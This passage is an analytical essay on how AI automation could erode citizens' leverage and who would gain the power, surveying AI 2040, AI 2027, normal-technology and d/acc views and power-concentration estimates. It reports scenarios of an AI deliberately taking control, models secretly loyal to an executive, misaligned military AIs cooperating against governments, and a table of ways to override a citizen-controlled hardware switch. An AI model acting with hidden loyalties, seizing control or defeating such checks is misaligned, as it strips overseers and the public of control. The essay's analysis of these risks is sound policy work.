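Buterin suggests that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs that would justify slowing down, such as unemployment above 25 percent. Mowshowitz asks who would honour such an agreement. By the time unemployment passed 25 percent, workers would also have lost much of their power to enforce it.

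### Does it strengthen states against citizens?

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI 2040 is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but calls its proposals profoundly authoritarian. He thinks they violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He would keep power divided among private actors and governments.

Alexander rejects this charge in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He distinguishes a rule's direct harm from the harm of enforcing it. The ban on cocaine, for example, led to police raids without warning and helped create drug cartels. Plan A would require data centres that train AI to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and to prove what code they are running. Most AI chips sit in enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant can supply,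 so inspectors would have little reason to search people's homes.

That is a good answer as long as advanced AI needs enormous buildings. Alexander himself warns that hardware and methods will improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous system, and that preventing this might take measures that seem authoritarian. This is one reason he wants to finish within a decade or two.

Plan A also protects citizens better from companies than from their own head of state. The other country's inspectors might notice a secret military project, but they would have less reason to object if a president openly used approved AI to watch his opponents.

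### People whom the economy no longer needs

Even with the slowdown, AI 2040 predicts that the American economy would grow by about 85 percent in 2032–33, doubling roughly every thirteen and a half months. It predicts that only 8 percent of Americans would have jobs by 2036–37. No step in Plan A prevents this job loss, so strikes and income taxes would lose most of their importance several years before superintelligence arrives.

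A citizen's dividend replaces wages. Governments limit how many robots and chips each country can add, and companies pay for permits, which cost about $200,000 per robot in 2032. According to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, most of the permit revenue goes to American adults. Each gets $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million a year by 2035. Alexander's introduction gives somewhat different amounts, so these figures are best treated as rough.

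A quick calculation suggests that the scenario's permit fees could cover the first payment. Paying about 270 million adults would cost $12 trillion. The American limit in 2032 is 80 million robots, and if each needed a permit that year, the fees would bring in $16 trillion before counting chips.

The dividend spreads income but not ownership of the robots. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, judge eleven economic policies separately on welfare and on agency. The dividend would do extremely well on welfare. Its effect on agency depends on whether people can stop a government from cutting it, and they could no longer do so by withholding work or taxes. A state that lived on permit fees would also closely resemble the rentier state that Drago and Laine fear.

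People could turn some of the money into power. Anyone who received $1 million a year could buy shares in AI companies, fund a political campaign or take the government to court. Kokotajlo expects competition among AI companies to keep them from manipulating elections, and his team hopes that trustworthy AI advisers will help voters judge politicians' promises. A government growing so fast could also afford to be generous. But all of this works only if the payments last long enough for people to build up savings, and if elections remain fair.

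AI 2040 gives foreigners a smaller dividend than Americans. A commenter on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* notes that the plan does this only because an equal dividend seemed implausible. It probably is implausible, most likely because foreigners cannot vote in American elections. Other countries join the agreement with little say in it, in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Their citizens would depend on the goodwill of two governments that they cannot remove and that do not need their work.

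The AI Futures Project's main answer to job losses is to slow AI development. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year, and *AI 2040* argues that the slower pace would make both job losses and concentrated power easier to handle. Voters could use those years to demand shares in the companies or a constitutional right to the dividend. They would have the most bargaining power at the beginning, when nearly all of them still had jobs.

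## Arguments that citizens will keep or gain leverage

Under Plan A, citizens lose their leverage as workers in the mid-2030s and have to rely on votes and dividends. Other writers doubt that firms will stop needing people so soon, or think AI will give citizens new kinds of leverage to make up for what they lose. In each of these arguments, either rulers and firms still depend on citizens, or law and technology give citizens the leverage that this dependence gives them now.

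### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet were.

"AI as Normal Technology" treats inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work as separate steps. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning had to happen on real roads without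 killing people. Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so AI may have to learn it one industry or even one firm at a time.

Figures showing rapid adoption of AI can mislead. Two years after the first mass-market product appeared, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. But trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer, and the figure doesn't show how many hours people spend on it. Similarly, a Stanford estimate that 88 percent of organisations had adopted AI in 2025, reported in International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026), doesn't show how much those organisations use it.

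When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of this work to consist of controlling AI by specifying what it should do, monitoring it and auditing the results. They think firms will mostly keep people in control without being forced to, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

If they are right, employers will still need large numbers of people, but it is less clear whether those people could win anything by striking. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared the worker of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. But while a crane stops when its operator walks out, an AI system that people only monitor will keep running unless somebody has built it to stop, so an employer could wait out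 a strike by accepting more risk for a few weeks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that when people must approve every AI decision, they tend to approve without really checking, or their firm loses to a less careful competitor. The empty office jobs in Laine's scenario fit the first case. Supervisors have leverage only where the work would soon go wrong without them.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) has not yet heard a reason why AI could not manage other AI. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing any job, including supervision, and train the next model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that recordings miss much of what good supervisors know. That is a reason to expect a delay before AI takes over supervision, and they don't claim to know what comes after the world they describe.

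### The argument after a year of rapid progress

In November 2025, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027*. They defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and work with others at least as well as the best people. They agreed that until strong AGI arrives, people who lose one task will probably be able to switch to another. They also agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed.

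The two camps thus mostly agree about what strong AGI would do to work. But *AI 2027* argues that companies can build it in a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor believe they can build it only through years of trial and error in the outside world.

All five thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not be discovering new science by itself. The expectation about science already looks doubtful, because AI had settled several long-standing mathematical problems by the end of 2026.

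The evaluation group METR then spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

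The *AI 2027* team shortened its forecasts mainly because of this finding, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). The team now expects AI to beat the top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. A year earlier, the three who signed the joint statement had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Narayanan and Kapoor had always said that the pace of research matters less than adoption, so faster research does not refute them. Narayanan's team found that over about two years AI agents had become much more accurate but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time is useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks, because a firm can give it only those. If any task might fail without warning, the agent is close to useless for automation.

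He also divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and taking responsibility for the result. Writing code was only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, a team would finish 1.5 times as fast, which is far too small a gain to make nine out of ten engineers redundant. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) add that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests.

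But Narayanan said in July that his framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, and gave self-improving AI as an example. METR was measuring an early form of this, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. At the end of 2026 the slow-adoption argument still describes most workplaces fairly well, but it offers much less assurance about the 2030s than it did when the essay appeared.

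Slow institutions can also hurt the people they protect. Diez (2026) complains in *Frontier Politics* that AI companies experiment constantly while democracies still work much as they did in the nineteenth century. A parliament that takes ten years to change how hospitals use AI may take as long to give patients or nurses a say in it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that institutions need serious reform but also value them as a source of stability.

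The larger gap is that Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI. A speaker in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argued that armies and governments face similar frictions, so having the best model on a company's server is not enough. Steckler's account of slow American procurement supports this. Slow adoption protects workers only if it holds across most of the economy. But even if it held across most of the army, a coup might need only a small part to automate.

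So by this argument, citizens will be needed as long as its premise holds. If the premise stops holding, their loss of leverage will only have been delayed. A twenty-year delay would still matter a great deal, because Americans would vote in ten federal elections in that time.

### Cheaper knowledge and organisation

Citizens could also make better use of the leverage they still have. The economist Lionel Page argues in *AI and democracy* (2026) that AI spreads expert knowledge cheaply and fairly evenly, which could strengthen voters in their dealings with politicians. A voter's AI agent could compare a minister's claim with the evidence and with what the minister said last year. Politicians who expected such checks would have more reason to avoid dubious claims.

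Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to research political questions became better informed and better at telling true statements from false ones. But they gained about as much as people do from an ordinary internet search, so the experiment doesn't show that AI gives voters much they didn't already have.

His Brazilian example is stronger, because it involves work that hardly anyone would do by hand. In 2016, activists launched a project whose software, Rosie, checks the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes the suspicious ones. Such exposure does much more harm to politicians who have to face voters or courts than to those who control both.

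Page says all this holds only if each person's AI serves that person, and if competition and openness keep companies from slanting what the AI tells people. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain breaks this condition before the election.

Page gives as much space to the opposite possibility. In East Germany's last years, the secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants watching 16 million inhabitants, or one watcher for about every 60 people. A state could use an AI agent to watch each citizen for a fraction of the cost. Page is mainly concerned with that cost, but the Stasi's 280,000 watchers could also warn a friend or stop believing in the cause. A state that replaced them with software would need fewer citizens to keep the others quiet.

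Steven Feldstein and Shreya Joshi found both uses of the technology in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), their introduction to a Carnegie Endowment essay collection. On the scale they use, the world average for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. China and Russia became more repressive, but scores also rose in countries that had usually scored low, such as the United States, Italy and Argentina. Feldstein and Joshi think AI was a big factor, because it has become cheap enough for poorer governments to use it to sift messages, bank records and drone footage. The scores also cover older methods such as internet shutdowns, so they can't show how much of the rise AI caused.

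Their hopeful cases come from three countries. In Hungary, people exposed official corruption and reached voters outside the state-controlled media, which helped unseat a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters used smartphones and social media to turn anger at nepotism into movements that forced their countries' leaders from office.

These cases show that connected citizens can still defeat entrenched rulers. But Feldstein and Joshi credit digital tools in general, and citizens in Nepal and Bangladesh relied heavily on smartphones and social media, so the cases provide little evidence about what AI itself adds. Such victories still depend on officials who count votes honestly and soldiers who show restraint.

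In the first section's worked example, better organisation raises q, the chance that people act together, but not s, the share of essential work that needs them. If q doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 and the other figures stay the same, conceding remains the better choice until citizens do only 20 percent of essential work, instead of 40. If surveillance then cuts q back to 0.3, the gain disappears. If s falls to zero, organising better makes no difference to the result. Better organisation therefore lets citizens keep leverage while doing less of the essential work, and would be most valuable in the years when people work alongside AI and can still refuse to.

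### Open models and defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin wants to make people harder to coerce. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. He calls this approach d/acc, where the d stands for both "defensive" and "decentralised". Small communities can look after themselves when defence is easier than attack. Otherwise, they need a strong protector, who can demand obedience in return. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, and secure software against hackers.

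In Emerson's terms, d/acc does nothing to make the ruler depend on citizens, but it could make citizens depend less on the ruler.

Open-weight models fit this approach. A company can cut off a customer who uses its servers, but neither the company nor a government can easily recall a model that people have downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor think powerful AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. Google has used language models to test open-source software for such flaws.

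The main reply is that a model is of limited use without the hardware to run it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a $50,000 machine can run ten copies of a good open model. If each of a town's 10,000 residents contributes $100, the town can buy 20 machines and run 200 copies. A company that spends $10 billion on the same machines can run two million copies of the same model, which gives it 10,000 times as much labour as the town.

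How much computing power people need depends on what they want the AI for. One copy of a good model is enough to read a tenancy agreement or find the weak points in a town's water system. Running a factory, flooding a country with propaganda or doing scientific research takes many more copies, which gives the owners of data centres an advantage. The bottleneck in chip production that would make Plan A enforceable could also let a hostile government decide who may run AI on a large scale.

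Open models also help criminals, as in the worse ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, where small businesses pay the big AI companies for protection. D/acc is meant to prevent this kind of dependence, so it needs defences to be in place before the attacks begin.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin acknowledged that superintelligence might arrive before defences were ready. He suggested that governments acquire the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a new authorisation every week. Each authorisation would cover every chip, so nobody could keep a favoured data centre running while the others stopped.

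Wide access to AI gives people technical power of their own, which makes up for some of the leverage they lose as they are needed less. This power helps them resist harm more than it helps them make demands. For example, someone with an open model and a secure phone is harder to spy on or cheat, but still cannot make a government build a hospital.

### Machines that need citizens' permission

A proposal published online in 2026 would give citizens a switch much like Buterin's. It is meant to avoid a weakness of universal basic income, which would leave people with no other income dependent on whoever could stop the payments. Instead, everyone on earth would be born a part-owner of the automated economy and live on the dividends, somewhat as in *AI 2040*. People could not sell or give away their share, except perhaps a small part, so nobody could lose it through debt or bad luck.

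A government could still change the law and stop the dividends. The proposal therefore adds control to ownership, in these steps:

1. Every automated asset, such as a factory or a robot, contains a hardware security module, a protected chip that holds secret keys.
2. The asset works only if this chip regularly receives a valid authorisation code.
3. Each person holds a digital share of the authorisation. It is switched on by default, and its holder can withdraw it at any time.
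4. A special body adds up the shares that are still switched on and checks them against a threshold, for example 75 percent.
5. If the total drops below the threshold, the codes stop and so do the machines.

In a population of 100 million, the machines would stop once more than 25 million people had withdrawn. People without jobs could again go on strike. In terms of Clark and colleagues' game, they would have something the government values, because production would stop if enough of them withdrew, and a credible way to withdraw it, because each of them could act from home.

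The threat would still be hard to believe, because people who stop the machines also stop their own food and medicine. The proposal would let them halt only part of production, and would route the dividends through several independent funds or countries so that no single authority could starve the strikers.

Another problem is that a 75 percent threshold would let a quarter of the population veto anything an elected government did, including a tax on the rich or equal rights for a minority. A 50 percent threshold would prevent that, but strikers would need twice as many people.

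The proposal leaves open how the switch would survive an attempt to get round it, and several groups would have the means:

| Who | How they could override the switch | What might make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| The body that counts | Report a false total or keep issuing codes | Several rival counters, and totals that anyone can check |
| Chip designers and factories | Build in a secret key | Inspections by people who don't trust one another |
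| Owners of machines | Remove the chip or build machines without it | Regular checks, and a ban on unlicensed robots |
| The government | Raise the bar for a stoppage, or punish those who withdraw | Constitutional protection and secret withdrawal |
| Commanders of an automated army | Seize the counting body and protect exempt factories | Putting military machines under the same switch |

The hardest choice would be whether the switch should cover the army. If military robots ignore it, whoever commands them can override everything else, but if they obey it, a foreign enemy could try to persuade or frighten a quarter of the population into disarming the country. Buterin's single signature for all chips would make exemptions harder, but it would also rule out partial strikes.

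Nearly all the safeguards in the table need inspectors, judges or engineers who are willing to stand up to the powerful. The switch therefore relies on law, cryptography and a much smaller number of people whose refusal still matters, instead of on millions of workers. It could make a secret takeover much harder, because someone would have to tamper with machines all over the country. It would do less against a ruler who already had loyal robots and was willing to act openly.

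Owners would also have to accept the chips. They have some reason to while a strike can still cost them money, but very little once their factories run without people.

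## Who ends up with the leverage citizens lose

When a firm stops needing its workers, they lose their leverage over it, and that leverage doesn't pass to anyone else. But the workers still need the firm's wages or products, so in Emerson's terms the balance of power shifts towards whoever controls the machines that replaced them. The published accounts differ on who that would be.

Davidson and colleagues count heads of government among the likeliest plotters, because AI could replace the people who might refuse to obey them. In Kastner's story of a secretly loyal model, the leader of an AI company ends up with the power. Power goes to a wealthy class in the case of Frase's rent collectors, Smith's Robot Lords and the families with robot licences in Laine's *A History of the Future*. In "The Intelligence Curse" and Plan A, it goes mainly to states as institutions, along with the companies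 they tax or license. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to pass to AI systems that nobody steers, while in the race ending of *AI 2027* an AI deliberately takes control. In that scenario's other ending, control goes to an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. Narayanan and Kapoor name no new holder, since they expect people to stay in control of AI for decades.

### How small a group, and for how long

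Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme if AI lets one actor or a small group acquire the power, that actor or group severely disempowers most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

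The AI industry already meets part of the first test. Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the computing capacity for AI. These firms depend on one another, which limits what any of them can do alone.

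Entrenchment is much harder to achieve. In the past, generals or board members have turned on their leader, workers and soldiers have withheld their cooperation, rivals have caught up, and leaders have died. Stead and Hobbs explain how AI could remove each of these limits. Loyal AI systems could replace the inner circle as well as the workforce, a lead in AI could help its holder extend that lead, and AI could keep applying a ruler's values after his death.

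Their definition of extreme concentration fits a dictator with a robot army better than a slow decline in citizens' leverage. Citizens could lose all their leverage to a wealthy class of two million families, which is hardly a small group, or to AI systems with no common plan, which are hardly an actor, without the result counting as extreme concentration. A whole country can also count as one actor, whether or not its citizens share in its power.

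### Three routes that can combine

In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who co-wrote "AI-Enabled Coups", describes several ways a small group could gain control, some without a coup. She starts from a world where power is unequal but still fairly spread out. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns more than 1 percent. Walmart, which has the largest revenue, takes about 0.6 percent.

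AI could shift leverage away from citizens through power grabs, through wealth, or by damaging people's ability to understand what is going on. Hadshar worries most about combinations of these. For example, a rich company can buy political influence, and people who don't know what it is doing won't object. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she said she gives wealth and public confusion more weight than Davidson does, though he also considers them important.

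The most ambitious economic route is for a country or company to outgrow the rest of the world. About half of the world's income, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and a firm with a temporary monopoly on AI could collect a good part of that. Suppose a country starts with half of world output and grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. Its share would pass 99 percent after about 20 years. A company growing at the same rate from Walmart's 0.6 percent share would take about 42 years to get there.

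The main difficulty would be keeping up such a difference for decades. Hadshar thinks the country or company would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. It would also have to accept the risk of a faction inside it later doing the same to everyone else. These requirements make this route look much less likely than an ordinary rise in the share of income going to owners.

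Her main written scenario relies less on growth. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, automates AI research, and the US government places all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex holds only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the president wants to block a merger that would give one company 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models forecast economic collapse and a Chinese lead if he does, so he drops the idea. Citizens who ask their own AI about the merger hear good arguments for it, usually from a model that one of the merging companies built.

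Apex never wins a majority on the council. It gets its way because the other members see the world through its software.

### Elections that continue but stop mattering

Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for the podcast, could not see why anyone would take away voting rights that people had campaigned for decades to win. Hadshar did not expect this to happen in the United States either. She described a country that keeps holding elections with less and less at stake.

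In one scenario, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, as they often do now, but increasingly leave the work to AI systems run by large technology companies. These systems are biased and select candidates who approve of what the companies are doing. Nobody has a job, and everyone's income depends on the state. The candidate who offers the biggest payments wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people read and believe, including whether they think AI systems deserve rights.

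Alaska's fight over its oil dividend fits this picture rather well. Voters there were active, but they were fighting over the size of a cheque, which is the only thing voters still decide in Hadshar's America.

Qureshi also asked why today's rich and powerful would let this happen, since most of them would lose influence too. Hadshar replied that a possible war, unemployment and arguments about AI rights would distract them. They might also struggle to tell the usual backroom deals from a permanent loss of power. And many could be bought off, because anyone who owned capital might become far richer.

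Voters might not trust what AI tells them, particularly about the company that made it. Hadshar thinks this distrust could help if the systems were blatantly biased, but that subtler bias would be harder to resist. She worries less about the general public than about journalists and judges, who may have to rely on AI to keep up with events.

Damage to public understanding is the weakest part of her case. She calls it the least studied of her three dynamics and accepts that AI could instead make people better informed. Yet the scenario depends on it, because voters who could see what the oligarchs were doing could still vote against them.

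The AI industry has so far struggled to gain influence through spending in open politics. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, followed a fund that entered the American midterm campaign to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Less than three weeks before the vote, the fund reported no new donations for the quarter, and the electorate wanted regulation. But funds supporting AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, so wealthy donors were partly opposing one another, and the public might have done worse if it had to rely on its votes alone.

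### A wealthy class without a plan

A LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration* argues that the leverage would go to owners as a group. Competition might shift profits from AI companies to chipmakers, or to the ordinary firms that use AI. Shareholders own all of these, so income would pass from workers to owners whichever firms did best.

A wealthy class is the easiest holder to imagine, because it could gain this leverage without anyone plotting. It may also be the least secure. The post uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. People can exchange one kind for another, as when a businessman pays for a politician's campaign, but doing so is often difficult. An influential FBI official, for example, would struggle to become famous or very rich.

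Owners who have only economic power still need someone to enforce their property rights. Kulveit raised this objection to Davidson, and Smith never explained how his Robot Lords would get their armies. If a government keeps control of the courts and police, its leader can turn on the owners when he no longer needs their cooperation. A wealthy class may therefore hold the leverage for some years and then lose it to someone with soldiers or drones.

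### Could a company overpower its government?

Cotra notes that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Auditors may likewise need AI to detect fraud by AI, and armies will need it to defend against other armies' AI. Relying on AI this way works reasonably well while several companies sell systems of similar quality, because a government can use one company's system to check another's.

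If one company gets far ahead, the only AI good enough to supervise its systems would be its own, so the government would be relying on the company to police itself. The company could sell the government AI that was secretly loyal to its chief executive, which Cotra compares to having foreign double agents run the whole state. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the American military.

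Either way, the danger depends on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research as well as people, since a lead of a few months matters far more when progress is fast.

One of Cotra's readers thought the government was much more likely to take over the companies, fully or partly. The executive branch would then decide which models to release and whose wishes they should follow, which would create another kind of concentrated power.

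*AI researchers don't understand the state* takes the objection further. It argues that a company that won the AI race would still have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. That would require control over every government on Earth, which governments would have little reason to allow. The paper criticizes many people in the field for treating governments as bystanders while companies compete for control of the future.

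That is a good question to ask anyone who joins a company to help the "good guys" win, but it is a weaker reply to Cotra. Governments can prevent only what they notice, and a company that controlled the American army's software would not need other countries' permission to begin.

### Where the 23 percent comes from

In November 2026, nonplus estimated a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

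Most of the 23 percent comes from routes that involve a head of government. The largest are routes where an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or where an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes through a company leader add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total. nonplus explains the difference mainly by the company's need to get past its own government.

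Other reasons also support this ranking. An autocrat already rules without effective checks, so he doesn't need a coup at home and only has to win the contest abroad. An elected leader legally commands the army and also depends less than a company leader on a sudden leap in technology. Hadshar told Qureshi that a head of state could make military AI personally loyal to him even if several companies were competing on equal terms, whereas a company would need a very large intelligence explosion to build a secret robot army. So if AI progress is slower than expected, the risk from company leaders should fall more than the risk from elected leaders.

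Some evidence points the other way. The three companies that control most of the world's AI computing capacity are American, so an autocracy would have a lot of catching up to do. Rich democracies have also been very stable. The LessWrong post cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski's observation that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen, though its author thinks Turkey may now be an exception. But those countries grew rich through their people's work, and Ross's research on oil suggests that wealth from other sources may not protect democracy as well.

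The figures are mostly judgement. nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. A model like this can keep a forecaster's estimates consistent, but it adds no new evidence.

Small errors also multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a company leader needs a long lead, the will to use it, an AI whose loyalty nobody detects, and a government that reacts too late. Multiplying four guesses of about 53 percent gives 8 percent. If each guess could be 50 percent higher or a third lower, the result could range from under 2 percent to about 40 percent.

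Other published estimates are no firmer and measure different things. The AI Futures Project's range of 2 to 20 percent covers only a single chief executive, and its members say the figure would be higher if they counted small groups. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the probability of stable autocracy as the default outcome above 50 percent, partly because of a simulation in which the chance to intervene ends around 2027. An autocracy could easily have more than 25 people in charge, so this estimate may conflict less with nonplus's than the figures suggest.

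The other 77 percent includes any world run by a few thousand shareholders or by a ruling party's upper ranks, so it is not necessarily good news for citizens. The 23 percent assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who gave superintelligence a 70 percent chance, and solved alignment a 70 percent chance if it came, would put the risk from these routes at about 11 percent, not counting the risk that misaligned AI takes power.

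### Whom the AI obeys

The accounts differ mainly on whether AI serves the people who control it and whether a government will stop its own companies.

| | The government stops its companies | It cannot or will not |
|---|---|---|
| AI serves whoever controls it | The state, or its head if courts and legislators cannot restrain him | A company leader if one firm is far ahead, otherwise a wealthy class or a leader allied with the companies |
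| AI pursues aims of its own | AI systems, once officials rely on them | AI systems, once firms and customers rely on them |

In the bottom row, it soon hardly matters which human seemed to be in charge. Cotra adds that misaligned systems in the American and Chinese armies might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed. The *Gradual Disempowerment* team told Hadshar that separating human from AI holders was arbitrary. She largely agrees, but keeps the distinction because it makes the subject easier to study. The two may look much the same to citizens without leverage, but the remedies differ. An audit that finds a secret loyalty can stop a coup, but does little about firms that replace people one department at a time.

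In the top row, a company leader can succeed only under an unusual combination of conditions. As the AI Futures Project acknowledges, Kastner's story assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want, but that nobody can confidently check which goals it has. These assumptions are in tension. If checking works, inspectors find the AI's hidden loyalty to the chief executive, and if alignment fails, he loses control to his own AI, although the takeover would look the same from outside until it turned on him. A president who openly demands loyal AI doesn't need the checks to fail, which is another reason to consider him the greater danger.

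If researchers can solve alignment only during a slowdown that governments organise, officials will probably be watching the companies closely. The AI Futures Project thinks a takeover by a chief executive would then be less likely. However, the slowdown would also put officials in a better position to take control of the AI.

### When a government stops its companies

Hadshar warns that a measure to keep one group from taking power can help another take it. Stricter government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for the officials in charge of that oversight. So even if a government can restrain its AI companies, citizens would still need a legislature, courts or rival agencies that could restrain whoever gives those companies orders.

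How the holder gained power also matters. Hadshar notes that a ruler certain of keeping power would have less reason to silence critics, and AI might make everyone rich enough that generosity would cost him little. But people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and nothing would force them to keep a promise. Shareholders who gained power without seizing it would not have been selected for those traits, but they would need citizens no more than a dictator would.

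A government that has the means to stop a company may not use them. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, and that President Trump signed it too. The commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

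The weak agreement does little to help officials see when a company is pulling ahead, and it gives Congress no reports of its own. Still, later governments could replace it with binding law, and one such agreement does not amount to an alliance between a president and an AI company.

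## In what order leverage goes, who is needed last, and why the accounts differ

A dagger (†) in this table marks an inference from an account. The account itself states everything else.

| Account | Lost first | Lost last | Dates | People needed last | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues | No fixed order | No fixed order, though elections may continue† | None | Owners and officials, for a while† | When no channel is strong enough to restore another† |
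| The intelligence curse, Drago and Laine | Entry-level office work | The vote† | Around 2030, in an example | Top executives, and manual workers until robots improve | One to five years after AI outperforms people at most work |
| AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues | Refusal by soldiers and officials | Strikes† | Capable enough AI plausible by 2030 to 2035 | The new ruler's closest allies† | When loyal AI can replace strikers and allies† |
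| AI 2027, race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues | Refusal by AI researchers† | Manual work† | 2027 to 2030 | Builders of robot factories, in 2028† | Probably December 2027 |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues | Refusal by AI researchers† | The vote† | 2027 to 2030 | Members of the Oversight Committee† | Perhaps 2028, in a private deal within the committee† |
| A History of the Future, Laine | Entry-level office work | Manual work, while elections continue | Office work around 2030, manual work around 2035 | Manual workers | Once a few families own the robots† |
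| Ten endings, Centre for Future Generations | Depends on the ending | Depends on the ending | 2027 to the early 2030s | People who supply chips, models and data centres† | Depends on the ending |
| AI 2040, AI Futures Project | Work | The vote† | Agreement in 2029, few jobs by 2036–37, superintelligence in 2040 | Officials and inspectors who can switch AI off† | The handover to AI around 2040† |
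| AI as normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor | Tasks that AI does more cheaply† | Supervision of AI† | Decades | People who control AI | None |

In most of these accounts, elections continue after people have lost their other leverage. A coup is the main exception, because it could end free elections while nearly everyone still had a job.

Rulers may also still need some people after it is too late for anyone to change the outcome. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, displaced workers build robot factories.

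### AI researchers and security staff

In *AI 2027*, 200 OpenBrain employees know about the company's best model in January 2027. Of these, 140 work on making AI more capable, 25 on security and monitoring, and only 10 on alignment. The researchers have leverage at this stage because AI cannot yet choose good experiments without them. By June, the best of them know that their work will matter for only a few more months. Security staff are in a similar position by September, when the company's AI runs its cybersecurity.

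It is less clear that AI staff would use their leverage for everyone else. The employees' one successful protest keeps the chief executive in the job. The employee who does most for the public leaks the memo about Agent-4, and a leak, unlike a strike, takes only one person. AI staff may therefore keep some leverage through what they know after the company stops needing their work, but only while they can still see what the AI is doing.

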